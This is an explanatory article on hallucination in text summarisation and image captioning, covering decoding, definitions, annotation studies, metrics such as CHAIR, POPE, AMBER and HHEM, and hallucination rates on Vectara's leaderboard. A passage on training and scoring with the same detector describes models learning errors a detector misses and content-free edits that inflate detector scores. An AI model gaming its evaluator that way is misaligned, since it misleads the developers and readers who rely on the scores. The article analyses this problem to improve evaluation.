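# Hallucination in text and caption generation, and how training, decoding and post-editing reduce it

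## What does it mean for a summary or caption to hallucinate?

In natural language generation, a hallucination is content in a model's output that the input does not support. The input may be a news article to summarise, a sentence to translate, a table of match results, a photograph or a recording. Hallucinated text usually reads as fluently as the rest, so a reader who has not seen the input cannot pick it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives two medical examples, a summary of a patient's form and a machine translation of the instructions for a medicine, in which an invented phrase could endanger the patient.

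Researchers try to reduce hallucination by changing the model's training, changing the procedure that picks each word, or correcting the finished text. Understanding this work requires knowing how a model produces text and what counts as a hallucination, though researchers disagree about how to define hallucination.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is added to the text, the model runs again and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

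To summarise an article, a language model takes the article as input, usually with an instruction, and generates the summary as a continuation. A vision-language model takes an image as well as text. Hugging Face's library documentation page *Text generation strategies* lists speech-to-text and vision-to-text among the uses of the same generation methods.

The model's direct product is a set of logits, raw scores with one for each possible token. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

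p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

Say an article reports that a ferry will stop on Monday, and the summary so far reads "The ferry will stop on". Suppose the model's logits are 2 for "Monday", 1 for "Tuesday" and 0 for "Friday", ignoring all other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Monday" is the most likely next word, but the probability of a wrong day is still about one third.

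Decoding is the procedure that then chooses a token. Slides from a University of Pennsylvania course describe it as a loop that computes the logits, adjusts them if needed, chooses a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Monday". Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and would name the wrong day about one time in three. Two common variants of sampling exclude unlikely tokens first. As the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides define them, top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability.

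Greedy decoding cannot revise an earlier choice, a weakness the University of Toronto (2026) course slides describe as the lack of an "undo". If the best first word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, their product is 0.18. Another first word with probability 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9 would have reached 0.36, but greedy decoding has already discarded it. Beam search keeps the K best partial outputs at every step, usually five to ten, and ranks them by the logarithm of their total probability. None of these procedures checks the sentence against the article, which influences the output only through the probabilities.

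Those probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. To make a summariser, developers traditionally went on to train it on pairs of an input x and a reference y, the reference being a summary that a person wrote. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), x), with the sum running over the tokens t of the reference.

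Training a model to maximise the likelihood of a reference text rewards it for reproducing that text, whatever the text contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that a text inconsistent with the input can still have a reasonable likelihood. Today's chat models also go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, and then alignment training.

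### Four summaries of one news item

Suppose this invented news item is accurate: "The ferry from Oban to Craignure will not run for three days from Monday while engineers repair its engine. About 400 passengers a day will need another route." Here are four possible summaries.

| Summary | Does the item support it? | Is it true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Craignure ferry will stop for three days for engine repairs. | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
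| The Craignure ferry will stop for three weeks for engine repairs. | No, the item contradicts it | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| The ferry to Craignure, on the Isle of Skye, will stop for three days. | No, the item names no island | No | Extrinsic hallucination, false |
| The ferry to Craignure, on the Isle of Mull, will stop for three days. | No, the item names no island | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, true |

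Generated text is faithful if it agrees with the input and factual if it agrees with the world. The summary that mentions the Isle of Mull is factual but not faithful. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one adds something a reader cannot infer from it. Paraphrases and sound inferences are not hallucinations. The same labels apply to captions. Calling a red bus blue is an intrinsic hallucination, and giving the driver's name is an extrinsic one.

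An intrinsic hallucination can also be factually correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the input.

Papers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing them. Ji and colleagues call content intrinsic when it contradicts the source, as above. Maynez and colleagues call it intrinsic when it misuses material from the document, even if the document merely fails to confirm the result. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the President, they count "President Obama" as intrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* defines "extrinsic" relative to the training data instead of the input. Many authors, including Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, now define "hallucination" as any false or fabricated output,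 whether or not there is an input to compare it with. Ji and colleagues trace the word to computer vision, where it first meant something useful, such as filling in plausible detail in a blurry image.

### Maynez and colleagues count hallucinations by hand

The 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues is the usual starting point for summarisation. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set of XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. For each article they collected five summaries, one from the dataset and four from models. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every span of words that the article did not support, and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic.

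The four models represent successive designs. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article. TConvS2S is a convolutional network that also receives the article's topics. TranS2S is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained from scratch on XSum. BertS2S is a similar transformer that starts from the weights of BERT, a model pretrained on general text. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked. The figures are percentages of the 500 summaries.

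| Source of summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Human reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Every model hallucinated in more than 70% of its single-sentence summaries, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. PtGen, which copies words from the article, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones, because it combined the copied words incorrectly.

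For the last column, annotators took the 1,869 model summaries with a hallucination and looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their figures support this for the four models combined, since about 94% of the summaries with extrinsic content failed the check. BertS2S did best, with just under 90% failing. "Erroneous" is a little strong, though, because a summary passed only if all three annotators judged all of it factual. A summary that added a correct date still failed if it also added a false name.

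The human references, in the bottom row of the table, had extrinsic content more often than any of the models' summaries. The journalists wrote these sentences to introduce their articles rather than summarise them, and included facts that the articles do not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were factual and left them out of the second check, so nobody knows how many of the additions were true. A model trained on such pairs of articles and references learns to add things, so noisy references are one suspected cause of hallucination.

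### Half of the added names and dates were true

A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got a much more favourable result from the same dataset in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 800 XSum summaries from BART, a newer pretrained model, and extracted 2,838 entities (people, places, dates and numbers). Two of the researchers and three graduate students labelled each entity. The article supported 1,921 of them, or 68%. Another 441 were extrinsic but true, 421 were extrinsic and not factual, and 55 were intrinsic. Slightly over half of the extrinsic entities were true, even though the annotators counted an entity as non-factual when they could find nothing about it online.

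One article quoted a "Mr Juncker" on the migrant crisis, and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article. In another summary, BART placed the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe", when it took place at the Lindt cafe. Cao and colleagues also count "France" as a true addition in the summary of an article about a wedding in "Mazan, Provence". Most readers would call that an inference, so whether an article supports a detail depends on how much background knowledge the annotator allows the reader.

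Several differences between the studies help explain why one found nine in ten additions wrong and the other only half. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries and required unanimity, while Cao and colleagues judged one entity, such as a name or date, at a time. Judging entities misses some errors, since a summary can invent an event without inventing an entity. BART was also a stronger model. We can't tell from the figures how much each difference contributes.

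Cao and colleagues then tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. For an entity e, with c the rest of the summary and S the article, they computed two probabilities:

- the prior, p(e | c), from a model that does not see the article
- the posterior, p(e | c, S), from a model that does.

They assumed that the article would do little to raise the probability of a wrong entity. A simple classifier used the two probabilities and whether the entity appears in the article. It gave each new entity the label of its nearest neighbours among the hand-labelled ones. It distinguished factual from non-factual entities with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for only checking whether the entity appears in the article. However, when it sorted entities into supported, true addition and false addition, it identified only 56% of the false additions.

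They also used the classifier in training, with a penalty for each entity in the references that it marked as non-factual. At a moderate penalty, the share of entities absent from the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, and word overlap with the references fell slightly. The share of entities rated factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but the same classifier had determined the penalties. A separate faithfulness measure rose less, from 34.6 to 37.3.

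In the 2021 version, Cao and colleagues also compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on a different news collection to find where the true additions came from. Many of these additions were probable only under the XSum model, which suggests that it had learned them from the BBC articles in its training set. Such knowledge becomes outdated. For example, a model that had learned to put "European Commission President" before Juncker's name would have kept doing so after he left office in 2019.

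### Is a true addition an error?

On the strict view, every statement that the input does not support is an error, so the Isle of Mull and the Isle of Skye are both hallucinations. A checker then needs only the input and the output. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats extrinsic content with caution, because nobody can verify it from the source. They say tolerance is very low for summaries and for text written from tables, and higher for open-ended conversation, where users want to be engaged as well as informed.

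Others accept background knowledge as long as it is true. Maynez and colleagues agree, despite their own numbers, because people naturally draw on what they know when they write summaries, and a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can help a reader follow the summary. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) add in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* that many of these entities from outside the source can be traced to an external knowledge base, where a reader can at least check them.

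Part of the disagreement is about what evaluators have declared to be true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those terms, and claims the terms leave unsettled are "unknown". If the reference world is the ferry item plus an atlas, the claim about Mull is true and the claim about Skye is false. With the item alone,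 both are unknown unless the evaluators also declare the item complete, so that whatever it leaves out counts as false, which is in effect the strict view.

The tolerant definition is only as useful as our ability to tell true additions from false ones. If half the additions are false and the best available classifier misses over two-fifths of those, it helps the reader little to know that the other half are true. This favours the strict definition wherever readers rely on the output to learn what the input contains, such as with patient records, financial reports, translations, and captions for people who cannot see the picture. The strict definition is also the only workable one for fiction and for source documents that contain errors.

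Summaries for lay readers often add explanations that aren't in the source. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examined 200 plain-language summaries of medical research, written by the original researchers. Expert annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanation, such as definitions and background, and 66% of those had nothing in the scientific abstract to check them against. The strict definition would therefore mark about 29% of all the sentences as hallucinated, even though many were there to help patients understand. *PlainQAFact* instead checks the explanations against medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, and the other sentences against the abstract.

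Newer benchmarks have begun to label true additions separately. FaithBench, for example, uses the category "benign" for hallucinations that a reader would find acceptable. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, find that too vague and define a class called Out-Dependent, for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. In their example, an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament, which a golf fan would not notice as an addition. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences from a range of models, including GPT-5. About 15% were contradicted or fabricated and another 9% were Out-Dependent, so the hallucination rate is 15% or 24% depending on whether Out-Dependent sentences count.

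## How is unsupported content measured?

Few research groups can annotate outputs by hand, as Maynez and colleagues did, for every change to a model, so most papers on reducing hallucination report automatic scores. These scores differ a lot in what they count as an error, and each misses some errors.

### Word overlap

The older scores compare the output only with a human-written reference, not with the source article or image. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how many words or short word sequences the two texts share. CIDEr does much the same for captions but gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

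Suppose the reference for the ferry item is "The Craignure ferry will stop for three days for engine repairs." A summary that changes "days" to "weeks" shares ten of its eleven words with the reference and scores 0.91 out of 1 on single-word ROUGE. The summary "Engineers need three days to mend the Oban boat" is faithful but shares only three words with the reference, so it scores 0.30.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compared ROUGE with people's judgments of faithfulness on sentences from XSum and from CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries stay closer to the wording of the articles. ROUGE against the reference had a correlation with those judgments of about 0.15 on CNN/DailyMail and at most 0.08 on XSum, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. The XSum result was too low to distinguish from chance. Measuring overlap with the article instead of the reference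 didn't help.

CIDEr can also score a caption with a hallucinated object above a correct one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph for which one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is correct. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. Across the captions of three models, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects was between 0.19 and 0.26.

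### Counting objects with CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with the objects in the image. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The bench caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, and one of the three is absent from the image. CHAIRi is therefore 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1/1. If we add the correct caption, which mentions two objects that are both in the image, CHAIRi for the pair falls to 1/5 and CHAIRs to 1/2.

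To find the objects named in a caption, a program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms. The list maps "player" to "person", for example, which is one of 80 object types from MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. To find the objects actually in the photo, the program combines MSCOCO's labels with the objects named in the human captions. It uses both because people leave things out when they describe a photo, and the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables.

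Rohrbach and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate captions for 500 images. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIRi raised it to 0.32. This modest improvement suggests that CHAIR measures something readers care about that CIDEr misses.

CHAIR checks for only 80 types of object, so it doesn't count an invented lamp or tree. It also ignores attributes and relations, so a caption can call a red bus blue, or put the cat under the table instead of on it, and still get a perfect score. Its synonym list is fixed, so it can miss or misclassify objects that appear under unexpected names.

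The score also depends on how researchers ask for the caption. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the same models once for a short caption and once for a brief description. When the request was for a description, LLaVA's average output grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Whether LLaVA or MultiModal-GPT had the better CHAIRi also depended on the request. CHAIR also favours captions that say less, since a caption that names no objects cannot contain a hallucinated one.

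Researchers still use CHAIR. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports CHAIR scores for its method, though it shades some of the scores in pink as potentially unreliable.

### Asking about objects with POPE

Li and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on parsing captions. Their POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and checks whether it answers yes or no. The standard version has 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each. Three of the six are about objects in the image and three are about absent ones, chosen in one of these ways:

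- random: any object that is not in the image
- popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. Its wrong answers were mostly "yes", so the drop means that it more often reports an absent object when that object is plausible. Some models of the time gave answers that hardly depended on the question. MultiModal-GPT, for example, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets.

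Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they reworded the question in four ways for LLaVA, its F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. F1 combines the accuracy of a model's "yes" answers with the share of real objects it confirms. The narrow range is weak evidence of stability because LLaVA said "yes" at least 95% of the time, and a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 however anyone words the question.

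A better argument for POPE is that models' answers to its questions match what they write in captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had denied seeing, and it confirmed all 664 objects that its captions mentioned. However, POPE does not measure how often a model mentions an absent object unprompted. A model might agree that an absent chair is there when asked, but never put one in a caption.

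### AMBER's paired scores

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, return to free description but add a score for coverage. Annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background ones such as the floor. The model receives the request "Describe this image." and a program calculates the following for each description:

CHAIR = 1 − (mentioned objects that are in the image / all mentioned objects)

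Cover = mentioned objects that are in the image / all annotated objects in the image

Hal = 1 if the description has any hallucinated object, otherwise 0

A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of things the annotators thought a model might imagine in that image. If the photo of the woman had four annotated objects, including her and her phone, the bench caption would score 0.33 on CHAIR, 0.50 on Cover and 1 on Hal.

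These results for four models from 2023 show why Wang and colleagues report the scores together. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | Cover (higher is better) | Hal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 |

Qwen-VL made errors in fewer descriptions than GPT-4V, but it also mentioned far fewer of the objects. Judged by Hal alone, Qwen-VL would look more faithful.

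AMBER also covers attributes and relations, but tests these only with yes-or-no questions, such as whether two objects touch. On questions where the right answer was "no", LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 83 for objects, 65 for attributes and 66 for relations. A model can therefore do well on objects, the only thing CHAIR and POPE test, and still get their colours and positions wrong.

Two details cause confusion when people compare papers. AMBER calculates CHAIR for each description and then averages the scores, whereas the original method pools the objects from all descriptions first, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. For the two captions of the woman, averaging gives 0.17 and pooling gives 0.20. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026), which pairs Hal with Cover, describes Hal as including attribute and relation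 errors, but by Wang and colleagues' formula it depends only on objects.

### Checking text against its source

No list of 80 object types could cover what a news article might contain, so measures for text rely on other language models.

Entailment checking uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A low probability that the source implies the summary suggests a hallucination. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the first researchers to try this on summaries, in 2019, found that models trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly. Durmus and colleagues got the same result a year later, with correlations near zero on both of their datasets. They suspect that these models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Later methods such as SummaC did better by comparing individual sentences and combining the results.

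FEQA, the method that Durmus and colleagues propose, turns the summary into questions:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in a summary sentence, for example "three weeks" in "The Craignure ferry will stop for three weeks".
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "How long will the Craignure ferry stop for?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source and finds "three days".
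4. The program measures the word overlap between the two answers, and averages this over all the questions.

FEQA's correlation with human judgments was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, much higher than anything else tested but still low. In a manual check of 100 questions, the question-answering model behaved correctly on 78. The final step, which compares answers by word overlap, is also crude. "Three weeks" and "three days" share one word out of two, so this error would get half credit, while a correct answer loses credit if the source uses different words.

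A trained detector learns to judge the source and summary directly, without using questions. The best-known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the software company Vectara. Its first version was a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3. HHEM scores a summary from 0 (no support in the source) to 1 (full support). In its own tests, Vectara treats a score of 0.5 or lower as a hallucination. This threshold is a convention, and a higher one would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The score does not show which part of the summary is wrong.

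The remaining option is a language-model judge, a general chat model instructed to find unsupported content. Some judges check the whole summary at once, and others first split it into separate claims. The main worry is that the judge may rely on facts from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles with altered facts. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above one that matched the altered article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The error is rare even with altered articles, but it matters under the strict definition of hallucination, which includes true content that the source doesn't support.

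### How well detectors agree with people

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to test detectors on difficult cases. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most. After they removed passages with problems such as stray advertisements, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

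Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspicious spans. Two or three people worked on each summary, and they labelled each span as one of the following:

- unwanted: clearly a hallucination, and either contradicted by the passage or neither supported nor factual
- benign: clearly a hallucination, but one that common knowledge or reasoning supports and a reader would accept
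- questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

The specialists often disagreed. Their agreement in the first round was as low as 0 for some batches, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, it reached 0.68 for separating unwanted summaries from consistent or benign ones.

Bao and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on faithful ones. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 58%, and the open version of HHEM got 51%. Bao and colleagues chose the articles because detectors disagreed about them, and they used several of the tested detectors to make that choice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how detectors perform on ordinary summaries, though people sometimes quote them as if they showed that detectors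 are useless.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on FaithBench and three other collections of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact has summaries by models from before ChatGPT, while RAGTruth and TofuEval have summaries by models such as GPT-3.5. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent when each detector reads the whole summary. MiniCheck is a trained detector, shown here in its largest version, and GPT-4o and o3-mini serve as judges with the best of three prompts.

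| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

On data other than FaithBench, the two judges were correct about 80% of the time. HHEM is much smaller, with 110 million parameters, and did better on FaithBench (66.7%) when another model first split the summaries into claims.

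Tamber and colleagues then introduce FaithJudge, which helps the judge assess a summary by showing it other models' summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. With nine such examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. These results exclude benign and questionable summaries, on which the judge was much less reliable.

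FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It put six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's older ranking with HHEM. But FaithJudge only works for articles that people have already annotated. When two models make the same mistake about an article, the annotation of one largely reveals the answer for the other. FaithJudge is therefore useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but not for new documents.

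### Errors in the human labels

Studies from 2026 suggest that some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. The models agreed with the existing labels between 86% and 89% of the time. This is less impressive for SummEval than it sounds, because 82% of its summaries are labeled "consistent", so a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the labels 82% of the time.

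Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the labels did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models had flagged a hallucination in a summary labelled consistent, and the reviewers sided with the models on 43. In another 40, both models had found none in a summary labelled as hallucinated, and the reviewers sided with the models on 27. So the original annotators seem to have missed errors more often than they flagged errors that weren't there. However, the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. They also did not check the summaries on which everyone agreed, where models and annotators may have missed the same errors.

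Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, offer an explanation for the missed errors. By the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators who give a summary a single label go by their overall impression and pass it if most of it is right. To test this, they had five small language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the judgments by taking either the worst sentence or the average of all sentences. On two benchmarks, the human labels matched the average better than the worst sentence for all five models, and on the other two for three of the five.

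The language models make mistakes too, so Zhang and colleagues reviewed a sample of sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful". Of these 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. If the labels are lenient, the comparisons above could favor a lenient detector over a strict one that is correct, because the lenient detector matches the labels more often.

Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, examine detectors that mark the exact words at fault. In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, names or sentences. Even people do badly on the stricter scores. When Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator in one dataset with the majority of the others, the score was 0.65 for overlapping characters but only 0.29 for identical boundaries.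 They propose a looser score that accepts any prediction inside an annotated span. Its obvious flaw, which their own test shows, is that a prediction one character long gets full marks.

### Training and scoring with the same detector

Developers also use detectors to choose training examples, reward a model during training, or find sentences that need correcting. If the same detector then scores the result, the improvement will look larger than it is.

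Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain a hallucination, and a detector catches 20 of them with no false alarms. If training then removes only those 20 errors, the measured hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, while the true rate falls from 30% to 10%. If the model instead learns to make errors of the kind the detector misses, the measured rate can drop to zero with no real improvement.

A captioning model's CIDEr score can improve while the model hallucinates more. Rohrbach and colleagues compared models before and after training that directly rewarded a high CIDEr score. One model's CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

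Hallucination detectors have weaknesses that training could exploit. Ramprasad and Wallace added stock phrases with no real content to summaries. This raised several detectors' scores, often by more than the difference between a less factual model and a more factual one. Adding a random source sentence to a flawed summary often raised scores as much as correcting the flaw did. The GPT-4o-mini judge was much less susceptible to these edits. Ramprasad and Wallace made the edits themselves rather than training a model to make them, but a model rewarded by one of the weaker detectors might learn to make the same edits.

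Training and test questions sometimes share a format. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on about 160,000 POPE-style yes-or-no questions, using MSCOCO's 80 object types, and then tested on POPE. A better score could simply mean that the model has learned to answer this type of question. In a more convincing experiment from the same paper, training the model on a different task still improved its POPE accuracy.

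A second, unrelated measure gives some idea of how much of a gain is real. Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with their own classifier and saw a smaller rise on a separate faithfulness measure than on the classifier, though the two scales differ. Human readers are a better check. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, uses one language model to find hallucinated spans and another to grade the summaries, so both may miss the same errors. But its evaluation also had people read the original notes and pick which of two summaries had more unsupported content.

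## How often do current systems add unsupported content?

Published hallucination rates for recent systems run from about 1.5% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies counted and how difficult their inputs were, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how the study was designed. The best-known figures come from Vectara, which uses its HHEM detector to rank models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Other researchers have measured hallucination in products already in use, such as Google's search summaries and a hospital record system.

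### Vectara's leaderboard

In November 2025 Vectara rebuilt its leaderboard because the leading models had similar scores on the old one. The prompt asks each model to summarize a passage in at most a fifth of its length, without drawing inferences or using outside knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags, excluding refusals, which Vectara reports separately.

Vectara's old leaderboard used 1,000 articles. The new one has 7,731, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. Its examples include an easy news article about panic attacks and a difficult passage from a media processor's manual that explains which pins determine the device's boot order.

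Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%.

These rates were much higher than on the old leaderboard. Vectara had re-tested many of the same models, so the rise reflects a harder test rather than worse models. Rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

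With this many articles, chance would move a rate of 13.6% by less than one percentage point. Detector errors are a bigger concern. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a perfect model would get a rate of 3%, so small gaps between the leading models may not reflect real differences. Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, and advertises them at the end of its leaderboard announcement. It scores the summaries with a commercial version of its own detector. It keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on the test but also means outsiders can't check the results.

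The launch results are now a year old. *hallucination-leaderboard*, an entry in the software directory dev.co, lists over 100 models on the leaderboard and dates the last update to May 11, 2026, so even that version predates the newest models.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and several other models with hallucination rates above 10% are reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. Vectara had earlier reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, hallucinated more than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3. That comparison is more informative than most because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model.

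Tamber and colleagues got different results with FaithJudge, their judge guided by human-marked examples. Their *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for twelve models. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later version of R1 had rates of 6.7% and 9.8%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, had 15.9%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at 12.5%, did slightly worse than its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1, at 11.9%.

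Several reasoning models did badly on Vectara's test, but this doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. The models also differ in size and training, and Vectara does not test any explanation in its announcement. Reasoning models may draw conclusions as they work and then include them in the summary, which the prompt forbids. Alternatively, HHEM may flag sound inferences that a person would accept. A much better test would be to run one model with its reasoning switched on and off, and have people check both sets of summaries.

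### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results, with links to supporting pages. Google says that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from retrieved pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this on 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them.

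A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. It gave 98,020 claims one of these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
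| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
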